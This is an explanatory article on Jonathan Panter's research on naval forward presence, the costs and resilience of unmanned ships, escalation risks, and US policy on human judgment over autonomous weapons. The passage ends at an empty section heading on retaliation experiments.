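# Jonathan Panter on naval autonomy and the limits of machine learning in weapons

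## Panter's career and the terms of the debate

Jonathan Panter is an American political scientist and former naval officer who writes about unmanned ships, escalation at sea and artificial intelligence in weapons. The US Navy wants unmanned ships because they could expand the fleet sooner and for less money than building ordinary warships would. Since 2021, Panter has examined which tasks machines can take over from people in naval war, and where people must then exercise judgment.

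### From the surface fleet to political science

Panter studied government at Cornell University and then became a surface warfare officer in the U.S. Navy. According to The Org's *Jonathan Panter*, an online career profile, he served from October 2012 to May 2017 and deployed in support of the Sixth Fleet (the waters around Europe) and the Fifth Fleet (the waters of the Middle East). His biography in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* lists two operational deployments.

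He went on to a doctorate in political science at Columbia University, where he also coordinated a summer workshop on analysing military operations. In September 2024 he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow for 2024–25. He is now host and executive editor of Cogs of War, the defence-technology podcast and newsletter of the online outlet War on the Rocks. *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War* (Evans and Panter, 2026) announced the appointment in May 2026.

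The Stanton Foundation lists Panter's research interests as the Navy's forward presence, crisis management at sea, and the effect of unmanned systems on escalation, meaning a move from peace to war or to a more severe conflict. His academic work has mostly concerned forward presence. It has little to do with software, but it explains why the Navy is short of ships, which is a large part of the case for unmanned ones.

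### Forward presence and the shrinking fleet

Panter's 2024 Columbia dissertation is titled "The Illogic of Naval Forward Presence." Mills interviewed him about it in *Sea Control 559*, an episode of the Center for International Maritime Security's podcast. Forward presence is the practice of keeping combat-ready ships around the world to deter adversaries, reassure allies, respond to crises and police the sea lanes. *Rolling Back Naval Forward Presence Will Strengthen American Deterrence* (Panter, 2025) draws on his research to argue that three decades of this practice have shrunk and weakened the surface fleet, and that the United States would deter China better by doing less of it.

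His account starts with the Navy's own interests. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the Navy argued that an uncertain world required ships on the spot, and that this presence required aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and the large combatants that support them. The Pentagon's 1993 Bottom-Up Review, which set post-Cold War force levels, accepted this argument and stated that presence required more large-deck ships than the Navy would need to fight two major regional wars, the standard used to size the other services.

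That helped the Navy's budget at first. But large ships are expensive, so over time the Navy bought fewer of them, and the contractors and policymakers who gained from the existing designs resisted other kinds of fleet. Meanwhile, combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US forces in each part of the world, began requesting ships for nearly every crisis. Policymakers also got used to sending a carrier group, which was cheaper and less politically risky than a base abroad. The Navy met the demand by putting off maintenance. Ships retired early, the remaining ones were used more heavily, and shipyards without predictable contracts lost skilled workers. Panter puts the fleet at over 400 ships in 1994, a low of 272 under President Obama and around 300 in early 2025, with more than a third deployed at any time. He does not expect the Navy to clear its maintenance backlog before 2040.

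Panter's argument depends on a distinction between operational and structural readiness. Operational readiness is the ability of existing units to fight immediately. Structural readiness is the ability to keep producing forces through several rounds of a long war, which depends on things like spare hulls, repair yards and the wider defence industry. Money and ship-days spent on one are not available for the other. Panter charges that the Navy ran down its structural readiness to stay operationally ready for missions that often had nothing to do with deterrence.

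In 2017, two US destroyers hit commercial ships in separate collisions, and 17 sailors died. One of the official reviews that followed urged the Navy to prepare political leaders for the smaller worldwide presence that meeting its readiness standards would require. Panter studied the congressional hearings after the accidents and found that members still assumed the Navy could have both kinds of readiness at once. The resulting legislation dealt with matters such as officer training and sleep but did not change how combatant commanders obtain ships. Deployments fell for one year and then began rising again.

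The hearings are good evidence for the political half of the argument, because Congress had deaths, official findings and a concrete list of reforms before it and still did nothing about demand. The claim about fleet size is harder to establish. The United States had built the fleet of 1994 to fight the Soviet Union, and it would probably have shrunk somewhat after the Cold War however hard the Navy worked its remaining ships. Panter himself names cost overruns, stopgap budgets and several failed ship designs as obstacles to growth, and the 2025 article does not separate their effect from that of overuse. The claim about China is a forecast, and defenders of presence predict the opposite, that pulling back would embolden adversaries.

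In 2025, Panter's proposed remedies were a hard cap on the ships available to combatant commanders in peacetime, more work for allied navies, and subsidies for American shipbuilding. Unmanned vessels were not among them. They might add hulls quickly, but they still need yards, parts and people to repair them, and Panter thinks the Navy has used up those resources.

### Unmanned, autonomous and machine-learned

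"Unmanned" and "autonomous" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An unmanned vessel is a ship or submarine with no crew aboard, but a person ashore may be steering it the whole time. An autonomous vessel or weapon selects its actions without further human direction once activated.

US policy has a narrower test for weapons, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes the directive as classing a weapon system as lethal and autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An unmanned vessel that plots its own course but waits for an officer ashore to approve each shot therefore steers autonomously but is not an autonomous weapon. An unarmed vessel that only watches and reports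 also falls outside the definition, however little help it needs to navigate, because it engages no targets. Even a ship with a full crew can carry a weapon that meets the definition.

Uncrewed weapons also still need people to operate them. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most such systems depend on a continuous radio link to their operators and are useless when jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. Software that could carry on alone would solve that problem. The paper is not quite consistent on how close anyone is to having it. It states that nobody has fielded full autonomy on the platform itself, with Russia's V2U drone the nearest attempt, but later that Russia is already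 fielding fully autonomous systems. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine.

A system can be autonomous without any machine learning. A sea mine, for example, may explode when a passing hull disturbs the local magnetic field by more than a fixed amount. No person chooses the moment, and the mechanism follows a single rule that an engineer can read and test on either side of the threshold. The Pentagon makes the same distinction. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an unnamed defence official notes that not all autonomous weapon systems will use AI, though its role is likely to grow.

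Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by people. To make a program that recognises warships, engineers feed it a large set of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The program can cope with angles and weather that a rule-writer would never have thought to cover. It can also fail on a picture that looks ordinary to a person, and engineers cannot tell from the code beforehand which picture that will be.

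Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons that use AI to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that appear only in rare situations. Cummings is most critical of generative AI, which includes large language models (machine-learning systems trained on text that answer prompts in text), and judges it highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it reasons unreliably and partly because it is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Each new generation of models reasons better than the last, so the judgment about reasoning needs regular checking. Non-determinism arises because these models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, and designers can reduce it. Neither improvement would solve the problem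 of test and evaluation, the process by which a military checks that a system works as intended before and after it is fielded. Testers can go through the cases that a written rule distinguishes, but they can test a trained system only on a sample of situations, and they have to guess how closely that sample resembles the war in which the system will be used.

### Why the Navy wants many cheap vessels

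The Navy's interest in unmanned vessels starts with a shortage of ships. By Panter's reading, demand for naval presence will exceed the fleet's capacity well into the 2050s even under the Navy's most optimistic shipbuilding projections, and China's industrial base is far larger than the American one. China also has anti-ship ballistic missiles, such as the DF-26, with ranges well beyond a thousand kilometres. Sending a carrier or destroyer within that range risks an expensive ship and hundreds or thousands of sailors, whereas a navy can bear the loss of many cheap vessels with nobody aboard.

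In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, Horowitz (2026) argues that deterrence in the Indo-Pacific requires the Navy to change both what it builds and how it fights. "Precise mass" is Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap systems that are still accurate. CSIS illustrates the burden of using crewed aircraft with a US F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026. Recovering its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

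The same paper relies heavily on the example of Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The war shows what large numbers of drones can do on a land front with operators a short distance away. The Navy can learn much less from it about a vessel that has to cross an ocean and run for weeks with nobody aboard to make repairs.

Many small vessels suit distributed maritime operations, the US Navy's concept of spreading networked vessels over a wide area to sense and strike together. An enemy that finds the carrier in a traditional formation has found most of what matters, but against a dispersed force it has to find and hit many separate targets. Any vessel that detects the enemy can also pass its position to another that holds the missiles. All of this depends on reliable communications. Seapower's *JADC2 Panelists Express Fears of ‘No Joint Process’*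 reports that Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner raised this difficulty at a panel on JADC2, the Pentagon's project to link the sensors and communications of all the services. She argued that a Navy that cannot mass its ships has a harder time commanding them and has to work beyond line of sight, knowing that the enemy will contest its communications.

The concept therefore favours more autonomous unmanned vessels. A remotely steered vessel that loses its communications link must stop, go home or carry on by itself, and in a war against China the link will often be down when the vessel is most useful. How much a navy should let such a vessel do on its own is partly a policy question.

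### What US policy requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was last updated in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

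Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a working group advises on which weapons need that approval, with members from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and other offices.

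The weak spot is the word "appropriate", which has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some looseness is sensible, since an officer with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot deliberate like one planning a strike for next week. But a commander could satisfy the phrase by approving every target or by approving only a patrol area and a list of ship types. These are very different amounts of human control, which is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a weapon does.

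On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year thereafter. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to US troops and allies. He asked what would offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 requirements remain the current ones.

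Congress may settle part of the question. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" requirement into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

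There is also a dispute about what the directive should cover. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that gathers sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive in 2023, worries in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that generals who trust their dashboards too much may be a greater danger than killer drones. If he is right, requiring a person to control the final shot offers less protection than it seems to, because that person may be approving a target that software has already chosen.

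The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to buy and use these systems faster. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's initial operation, although a new unified command needs authority from Congress. The project's staff had until December 4, one of the memo's earliest deadlines, to direct the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialities) for those who will work with the robots.

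## 2021: The littoral combat ship and the case against removing sailors

Before it planned large ships with no crew, the Navy built the littoral combat ship (LCS), a class of fast, fairly small warship designed to run with few sailors and leave much of the maintenance to people ashore. In *The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet*, Panter and Falcone (2021) treat the LCS as the nearest thing the Navy has to a trial of an unmanned fleet, and they think the trial went badly. Johnathan Falcone was chief engineer aboard an LCS when War on the Rocks published the article in December 2021.

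### Fewer sailors, more contractors

The Navy expected the LCS to save money. It planned a core crew of 40, compared with 176 on the Oliver Hazard Perry-class frigates the LCS was meant to replace. A smaller crew would need less pay, fewer living spaces and fewer supply stops at sea. Swappable equipment packages for hunting submarines, clearing mines or fighting surface ships would let one hull do several jobs. The Navy could then afford many ships and spread them widely, as distributed maritime operations require. Planners now make much the same case for uncrewed vessels.

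According to Panter and Falcone, the savings disappeared because the ships still needed maintenance. A machine designed to run with little human attention is usually more complex than one that a sailor tends, so repairing it takes more training. The Navy wanted LCS sailors to operate their equipment and leave most of the upkeep to others. But the early ships kept breaking down at sea, and the manufacturers kept the manuals, parts and tools as their intellectual property. Regional maintenance centres and contractors did work that a ship's engineers would once have done, at a higher total cost.

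The Navy later raised the core crews by 25 percent, which would bring a crew of 40 to 50, and the number of support staff needed ashore tripled. In 2014 the Navy cut its planned purchases from 55 ships to 32. In 2019 Congress barred it from buying any more.

These figures, from Panter and Falcone, show that the small crew did not deliver the promised savings, but not how much of the overrun it caused. The LCS also had an unusual engineering plant and new software, and the Navy blamed most of its engineering failures on design flaws or faulty installation. A slower, more conventional ship with 40 sailors might have done better. Panter and Falcone argue that a crew able to make repairs would have limited the damage from bad design, a point they credit to Senator John McCain. LCS crews often could not make repairs because the Navy had planned for contractors to do that work in port.

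LCS sailors eventually recovered some independence. They learned their equipment by running it and watching contractors fix it, and some then took shore jobs at maintenance centres and training groups, where they could teach the next crews. Panter and Falcone doubt this can happen with an unmanned ship, since nobody is aboard to experiment with the equipment or watch the repairs. But the loss depends partly on the contract. If the Navy buys the technical manuals and has its own sailors do the repairs in port, they will still learn, though only from faults that last until the ship returns.

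Distance makes the problem worse. A contractor can fly out to a crewed ship under way, but an unmanned vessel has nowhere for a repair team to live. It has to go into port or meet a crewed ship, whose sailors then have two vessels to maintain. Sailors already maintain the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, this way, but it comes back after a few hours. A minor fault can become serious on a vessel that stays out for weeks.

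### The sailor as the last backup

Panter and Falcone also argue that ships without sailors are less resilient in combat. The Navy plans to put unmanned vessels ahead of aircraft carriers and other valuable ships, to track or engage the enemy first. If none of them survives the first salvo, the fleet gains little. So their survival matters more than people usually suggest when they call these vessels expendable.

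On one of the LCS's two hull types, engines failed repeatedly without anybody noticing, in part because fewer sailors were available to inspect the machinery. In 2016, USS Fort Worth suffered a catastrophic engine failure. Investigators found that the sailors on watch were poorly supervised and that the ship relied on people to do a job they had not been formally assigned or briefed on. The ship's leaders were busy with a separate engineering fault. In endorsing the investigation, the commander of the Pacific Fleet drew attention to the small crew. The Navy had adjusted LCS crewing three years earlier because of fatigue and gaps in the watch.

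The Fort Worth accident is weaker evidence about crewless ships than it first appears, because the main cause was operator error. A crewless ship has no overstretched sailor to make that mistake, and software could prevent an engine from starting until every step was complete. The accident does show that a crew can be too small for the work people still have to do aboard. The unnoticed engine failures are more relevant to crewless ships, which have only their sensors to warn of trouble.

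The more general argument is about redundancy, which means having backups for important equipment. Software can switch from a failed pump to a spare as well as a sailor can. But when the last spare fails, a sailor can still do some simple jobs by hand, such as putting out a fire with an extinguisher or aiming a gun whose electronics are dead. Sailors can also repair a broken system, which gives the ship a backup again. This matters in war because the enemy has a reason to keep attacking until the backups run out.

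Suppose a crewed ship and a crewless ship each have two water mains feeding automatic sprinklers. A missile hits each ship, starting a fire and breaking one main. Both ships switch to the other main and put the fire out. Over the next hour, sailors on the crewed ship patch the broken main. Then a second missile hits each ship, starting another fire and breaking the main in use. The crewed ship switches back to the patched main, but the crewless ship has no working main left, and the fire spreads and destroys it. If a third hit broke the patched main, the crew would still have extinguishers and portable pumps.

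The crewed ship has the advantage in this example because its sailors have an hour between missiles to make repairs. If the second missile arrived thirty seconds after the first, they would have repaired nothing, and some of them might be dead. Navies usually fire anti-ship missiles in salvos, so such a short gap is realistic. A designer can also protect an empty ship in ways that would kill a crew, such as flooding the engine room with inert gas the moment a fire starts. Panter and Falcone's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary breakdowns and attacks spread over hours or days than for one large salvo.

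### What Panter and Falcone recommended

Panter and Falcone did not conclude that the Navy should give up on unmanned ships. They accepted that some equipment is too complex for any sailor to repair at sea, and that a vessel with a narrow job done entirely by such equipment may be better off without a crew. They made three recommendations:

- The Navy should develop unmanned vessels in short cycles, with frequent changes, feedback from users and testing on land. The LCS followed one long, fixed plan, which carried design flaws into several hulls. The Navy could add sailors to an LCS to make up for failed systems, but it cannot do that on a vessel with no room for them.
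- It should use unmanned vessels only for missions in which surviving the first few salvos matters little to the longer fight.
- Where it depends on unmanned vessels for numbers, it should expect to salvage and repair some of them during the war, and to pay for more crewed support ships. Sailors can often keep a damaged ship afloat until a tug arrives, whereas a crewless ship may sink first.

Later evidence supports the advice on development. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a public summary of a classified report by Congress's audit agency, found that the Navy had locked in the requirements for its largest unmanned surface and undersea vessels early. In GAO's experience, this leads to long delays and equipment that is less relevant when it arrives. GAO recommended repeated design and testing, as leading companies do. But it attributed the Navy's slow progress to leadership turnover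 and competition for money, so the delays are not evidence that ships need sailors.

The other two recommendations conflict somewhat, because one limits unmanned vessels to jobs where the Navy can accept losing them and the other is to save them. The Navy can follow both only if it decides, for each type of vessel, whether it expects to get the vessel back.

### Ships and munitions

Marchant (2026) bases the argument of *Ships or Munitions?* on that choice. Some unmanned surface vessels are small warships that sail with the fleet, carry missiles or sensors, and come home. Others, more like mobile mines, travel to an area, wait there if necessary, and destroy themselves when they hit a target. Nobody has to repair, refuel or rearm these boats at sea, so most of what Panter and Falcone say about maintenance does not apply to them.

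Ukraine's Magura V5 sea drone is about 18 feet long, costs between $250,000 and $300,000 and can travel more than 400 nautical miles. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Swarm at Sea* credits these boats with destroying eight Russian warships and damaging six more within a year of their appearance. People still steer them over satellite links. In mid-2024, Russian helicopters and other aircraft made them much less likely to survive, and Ukraine has since armed some of its sea drones with anti-aircraft missiles.

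The Black Sea suited this kind of attack because the distances are short and Russia could not send in replacements after Turkey closed the Bosphorus to warships. In the western Pacific, the boats would have to travel much farther. Marchant points to the Corsair, a boat from the American firm Saronic that costs about $1.2 million and has a range of 1,000 nautical miles. The Navy could launch it from nearby bases, or from crewed ships waiting beyond the reach of most Chinese anti-ship missiles. Either way, people would still have to store the boats, prepare them and get them to the launch point, so some of the support burden that Panter and Falcone describe would return.

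Marchant also objects that missile-carrying unmanned ships cannot make up for China's lead in firepower. Fourteen American destroyers in the region would have 1,344 vertical launch cells, the tubes from which warships fire missiles, against 2,944 on China's largest surface combatants. These figures cover American ships in one region but all of China's ships in two classes, so they leave out American reinforcements. They also leave out China's smaller warships and land-based missiles, which would widen the gap. Marchant still thinks the Navy needs both kinds of vessel, but would emphasize munitions in the western Pacific.

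Attack boats fit the second of Panter and Falcone's recommendations because the Navy plans to lose every boat it uses. Mine clearance also fits it well. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026), acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said the Navy had used underwater drones to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which would have been impossible in contested waters without them.

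### What happened with drone aircraft

The US military has much more experience with remotely piloted aircraft than with unmanned ships, and that experience partly contradicts the argument about cost. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* compared the Air Force's surveillance drones with its crewed surveillance aircraft. The MQ-9 Reaper peaked at almost 1,500 flying hours per aircraft per year, while most crewed types flew between 400 and 800. Personnel costs vary little with flying hours, so the drones cost considerably less per hour.

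Total personnel and spending did not fall, though, because commanders used the drones for more surveillance. In fiscal year 2017, the Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator, flew 385,000 hours, about six times as many as all crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The crewed U-2 kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year even as the unmanned Global Hawk, which can do many of the same jobs, passed 32,000. A group of four Predators or Reapers needed 49 people to control missions and another 59 at a forward base to launch and recover the aircraft.

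As on the LCS, much of the work moved elsewhere, but this time the military got far more for its money. It is uncertain whether the same would happen at sea, because mechanics can inspect a drone aircraft between flights but not a ship on a long patrol. The effect on demand seems more likely to carry over. Panter's research on forward presence describes commanders who ask for more ships whenever ships are available, and cheaper vessels could lead them to ask for even more.

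### American unmanned vessels in late 2026

The Navy's unmanned ships should provide the most direct test. Until 2025 the Navy planned separate large and medium vessels, and Congress questioned whether their engines could survive an ocean crossing without a crew. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes how the Navy then merged the two programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which would carry weapons or sensors in containers. These containers resemble the LCS's swappable packages, but this time the Navy wanted proven commercial designs and existing military equipment, which should avoid some of the LCS's trouble with new systems.

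Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel*, reports that the Navy ordered 30 medium vessels in September 2026, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. The first should arrive by the end of September 2027. The Hudson Institute had put the large vessels in the earlier plan at $100 million to $200 million each, and suggested that a highly automated ship with a full crew would be a better use of the money. Crew quarters and salaries are harder to justify on a $40 million vessel. But the purchase price excludes upkeep, and upkeep used up the expected savings on the LCS.

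One older prototype, Seahawk, is already deployed. It left San Diego this autumn with the USS Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group, the first unmanned vessel of its size to deploy with one. Its builder, Leidos, delivered it in 2021 under a contract worth about $35.5 million. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that its machinery is meant to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance. The Navy does not appear to have published figures on how often Seahawk breaks down or how much work it needs in port. The crewed ships travelling with it may be able to help it, so this deployment is an easier test than a long patrol alone. Leidos was also among the companies that lost the September competition, so even an excellent record for Seahawk would not establish how the new vessels will perform.

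The most ambitious attempt to answer Panter and Falcone is USX-1 Defiant, a 180-foot ship that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, designed never to have anyone aboard. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* reports a goal of 90 percent reliability over a year at sea. DARPA also made the hull simple enough for small tug and yacht yards to maintain. If the design works, it will weaken the claim that removing sailors makes a ship more complicated and more dependent on specialists.

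Defiant has not yet shown that it can operate reliably for long periods without a crew. According to *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, DARPA's running log of the project, the ship reached the Pacific on September 4, 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in its first five days. It also tested a refuelling system with nobody aboard, using water in place of fuel. By the end of the month it was in Long Beach, California, where engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. TWZ, a defence news site, had reported that DARPA expected a demonstration lasting several months. In late March 2026, the ship was still in acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery-control software. DARPA calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem". Prototypes often need changes after their first voyage, so these changes do not mean that the ship failed, but reliability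 is the difficulty that Panter and Falcone predicted.

The Navy also has no system for repairing medium and large unmanned vessels overseas. Justice (2026), in *Broken Drone, Far from Home*, points out that these vessels need much the same care as warships, including changing oil filters, replacing seals, scraping off barnacles and recalibrating sensors. With no crew to do this on patrol, they have to go into port. Justice imagines an underwater drone in Indonesian waters that reports a fault and has to travel 3,000 miles to Japan, which takes 15 days. Justice proposes a network of small ports with the staff, parts and legal agreements to do the work. That would need many people ashore, as the LCS did. The Navy has not yet run enough of these vessels for long enough to know whether it would cost more than keeping sailors aboard.

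## 2023: Unmanned vessels as sensors and the risk of escalation

In 2023 Panter turned from the cost of unmanned ships to whether they could start a war or make one worse. *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, which the Center for International Maritime Security published that April, disputed many naval officers' assumption that unmanned ships would reduce both risks. They reasoned that when an enemy destroys a ship with nobody aboard, no sailors die, so the public has less reason to demand revenge and the government can more easily let the matter drop.

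### Two lost drones

Two incidents in the air seemed to support the officers. On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea and damaged its propeller, causing it to crash. The United States did not retaliate with force, and Panter thinks the Russians probably expected that. He contrasts this with late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British RC-135 surveillance plane. Defence officials later indicated that the consequences could have been severe.

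The other drone was a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk worth about $130 million, which Iran shot down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. President Trump ordered a strike in response and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to Philip Tracy in the Australian defence journal The Forge (February 2026). The United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, quotes Trump's explanation: "We had nobody in the drone." The absence of a crew helped to restrain him, but the loss of the drone still nearly led to a US strike on Iran.

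Panter did not think such cases could settle the question for ships. Most unmanned vessels under development would work in teams with each other and with crewed ships, so an attack on one could weaken many. Navies also had almost no record of using unmanned vessels. He therefore looked for clues in research on how governments bargain in a crisis, how conventional wars can turn nuclear by accident, and how conflicts escalate in cyberspace.

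### How an empty ship could worsen a crisis

A navy that believes nobody will fight over an empty vessel may send that vessel closer to an adversary's coast or defences than it would send a crew. The adversary may then conclude that an attack is coming. Economists call this kind of risk-taking moral hazard, and the usual example is a person who takes more risks because an insurer will pay for the damage.

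Unmanned vessels could also change how governments make threats. In a crisis, each side wants the other to believe that it will fight, although neither wants a war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described one solution: create a dangerous situation and then "tie your own hands" so that only the opponent can prevent disaster, by backing down. Panter thinks an autonomous vessel that nobody can recall would be ideal for this, for example in running a blockade.

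Suppose a country's warships surround an island, and their commander threatens to fire on anything that crosses a certain line. The island's ally sends an unmanned supply ship towards the line. If nobody can recall the ship, only the commander can prevent a clash, by letting it through. If the ally's operators can still turn the ship around, the commander can stand by the threat and wait for them to do so.

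Both ships look the same from the bridge of a warship, so the commander has to guess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that letting the ship through is worth 0 to the blockading side, making it turn back is worth 1, and a clash is worth −4. If the commander believes with probability *p* that nobody can recall the ship, blocking it has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below one in five, so the ally only has to persuade the commander that the probability is higher than that.

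An ally that can recall its ship therefore has a reason to claim it can't, since the lie brings the same bargaining power and the ally keeps a secret way to back down. But once commanders have caught a few such bluffs, they will give way less often, and eventually one of them will refuse to yield to a ship that really cannot stop.

The tactic has a weakness, however. Troops stationed in harm's way make a threat believable because their government could hardly ignore their deaths, but nobody dies when a supply ship with no crew is sunk. If the officers are right that governments tolerate such losses, the blockading side loses much less than 4 in a clash, and the commander can sink the ship or tow it away.

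Autonomy also makes it harder to judge what an opponent intended. Software written by the owner's programmers might steer an autonomous vessel into another country's waters, though none of them may have foreseen it. If the owner calls it an error, the other government has to decide whether to believe that. Governments already struggle with this when people are in charge. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Washington called it an accident, but as Tracy recounts, Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression.

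A similar doubt arises when a vessel breaks down. A drone aircraft that someone has tried to hack returns within hours to a base where technicians can examine it, but an unmanned ship may be weeks from port with nobody aboard to inspect or repair the equipment. Officers ashore have to decide whether a part failed or an enemy attacked and, if it was an attack, whether it was the start of a war.

Panter also worried that an enemy might mistake a crewed vessel for an empty one. In 2021 the Navy expected its large unmanned ships to need small crews for several years. An enemy could fire on such a ship, kill sailors, and then have to convince an angry government that it had not known they were aboard. This risk has probably shrunk since. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025) cites an August 2025 news report that the Navy was moving away from vessels that can sail with or without a crew.

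Panter thought the greatest danger was an attack that spreads through the fleet. A hacker who gets into one vessel may be able to reach others through the network, and disabling a single communications satellite could cut off every vessel that relies on it. The Navy might then lose much of its ability to hunt submarines, for example, without anyone firing at a crewed ship. A government that fears such a loss has a reason to strike first, as does an adversary that knows how to cause it but may later lose the chance. Panter could not say how likely this was, partly because the Navy keeps its work on protecting these vessels secret.

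He concluded that unmanned vessels would make human judgment more important, although people would exercise much of it earlier and from farther away. Officers would increasingly design, regulate and manage automated systems. They and their political leaders would have to decide how close to an adversary a vessel may go and how much proof of an attack to require before responding.

### Sensors and their limits

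One danger Panter described involves unarmed vessels. Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find and destroy. A government that believes an enemy has located its submarines may feel pressure to launch the missiles before it loses them. At present, the US Navy hunts submarines mainly with warships, attack submarines and aircraft that carry both sensors and weapons. In a more dispersed fleet, small underwater drones could do much of the listening. Panter feared that the Navy would spread these drones widely because they seemed harmless.

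He also acknowledged contrary work by the political scientists Jonathan Caverley and Peter Dombrowski, which suggests that separating sensors from weapons could calm a crisis by making it easier to tell defensive forces from offensive ones. That would help only if the adversary believed the sensors were not guiding weapons elsewhere, and guiding such weapons is much of the sensors' purpose in distributed maritime operations.

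Six months later, in *Unmanned Vessels as Sensors in U.S. Naval Operations*, Panter (2023) called sensing one of the least controversial uses of unmanned vessels. It avoids the legal and ethical problems of letting machines use force. Sensors also weigh less than weapons, so the vessels can be smaller, and some can run on solar power and stay at sea longer. The October article does not discuss the danger to missile submarines that Panter had described in April.

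The Navy needs such vessels because the enemy is hard to find at sea. Ships can switch off their radars and radios or hide among merchant traffic, and submarines can hide underwater. Warships carry few missiles, cannot easily reload in wartime, and are very hard to defend against anti-ship missiles. A fleet therefore gains a lot by striking first and choosing the right targets. Small surface vessels can look for ships and listen for their transmissions, while underwater vessels can listen for submarines and measure the depth, temperature and salinity that affect how sound travels.

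Panter also described several limits. A small boat cannot see far, because its cameras sit close to the water and the Earth curves away beneath its line of sight. He gave no figures, but an independent calculation with the standard formula shows the size of the problem. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.57 times the square root of the height of the eye in metres:

| Position of the camera | Height | Distance to the horizon |
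|---|---|---|
| Small unmanned boat | 2 m | 5 km |
| Mast of a large warship | 30 m | 20 km |
| Aircraft | 3,000 m | 196 km |

The area of sea within the horizon grows in proportion to height, so it would take at least 15 of these boats to cover as much water as one camera on the warship's mast. The gap is smaller when the target is tall. The top of another 30-metre mast would be visible from the boat at about 25 km and from the warship at about 39 km. A taller boat would have a longer view, but Panter notes that larger vessels are harder to engineer and easier for an enemy to target electronically.

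An enemy can also capture an unmanned boat, so a navy that expects to lose some should not fit them with its most advanced equipment. Large numbers of sensors produce huge amounts of data. The Navy has to store it, send it over secure links with limited capacity, and have people check the AI that interprets it. Processing more of the data aboard would ease the load on the links but also put more valuable software within an enemy's reach.

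The Navy now uses unmanned vessels as sensors against drug smugglers. Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone Voyager Helps Navy Seize $81M in Cocaine* (2026), a press release, describes a group of these boats watching the waters near Panama and the Galápagos Islands under a contract that the Navy has extended for $16.3 million. The setting is favourable because smugglers are much less able than the Chinese navy to jam communications or sink the boats.

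### Experiments on retaliation

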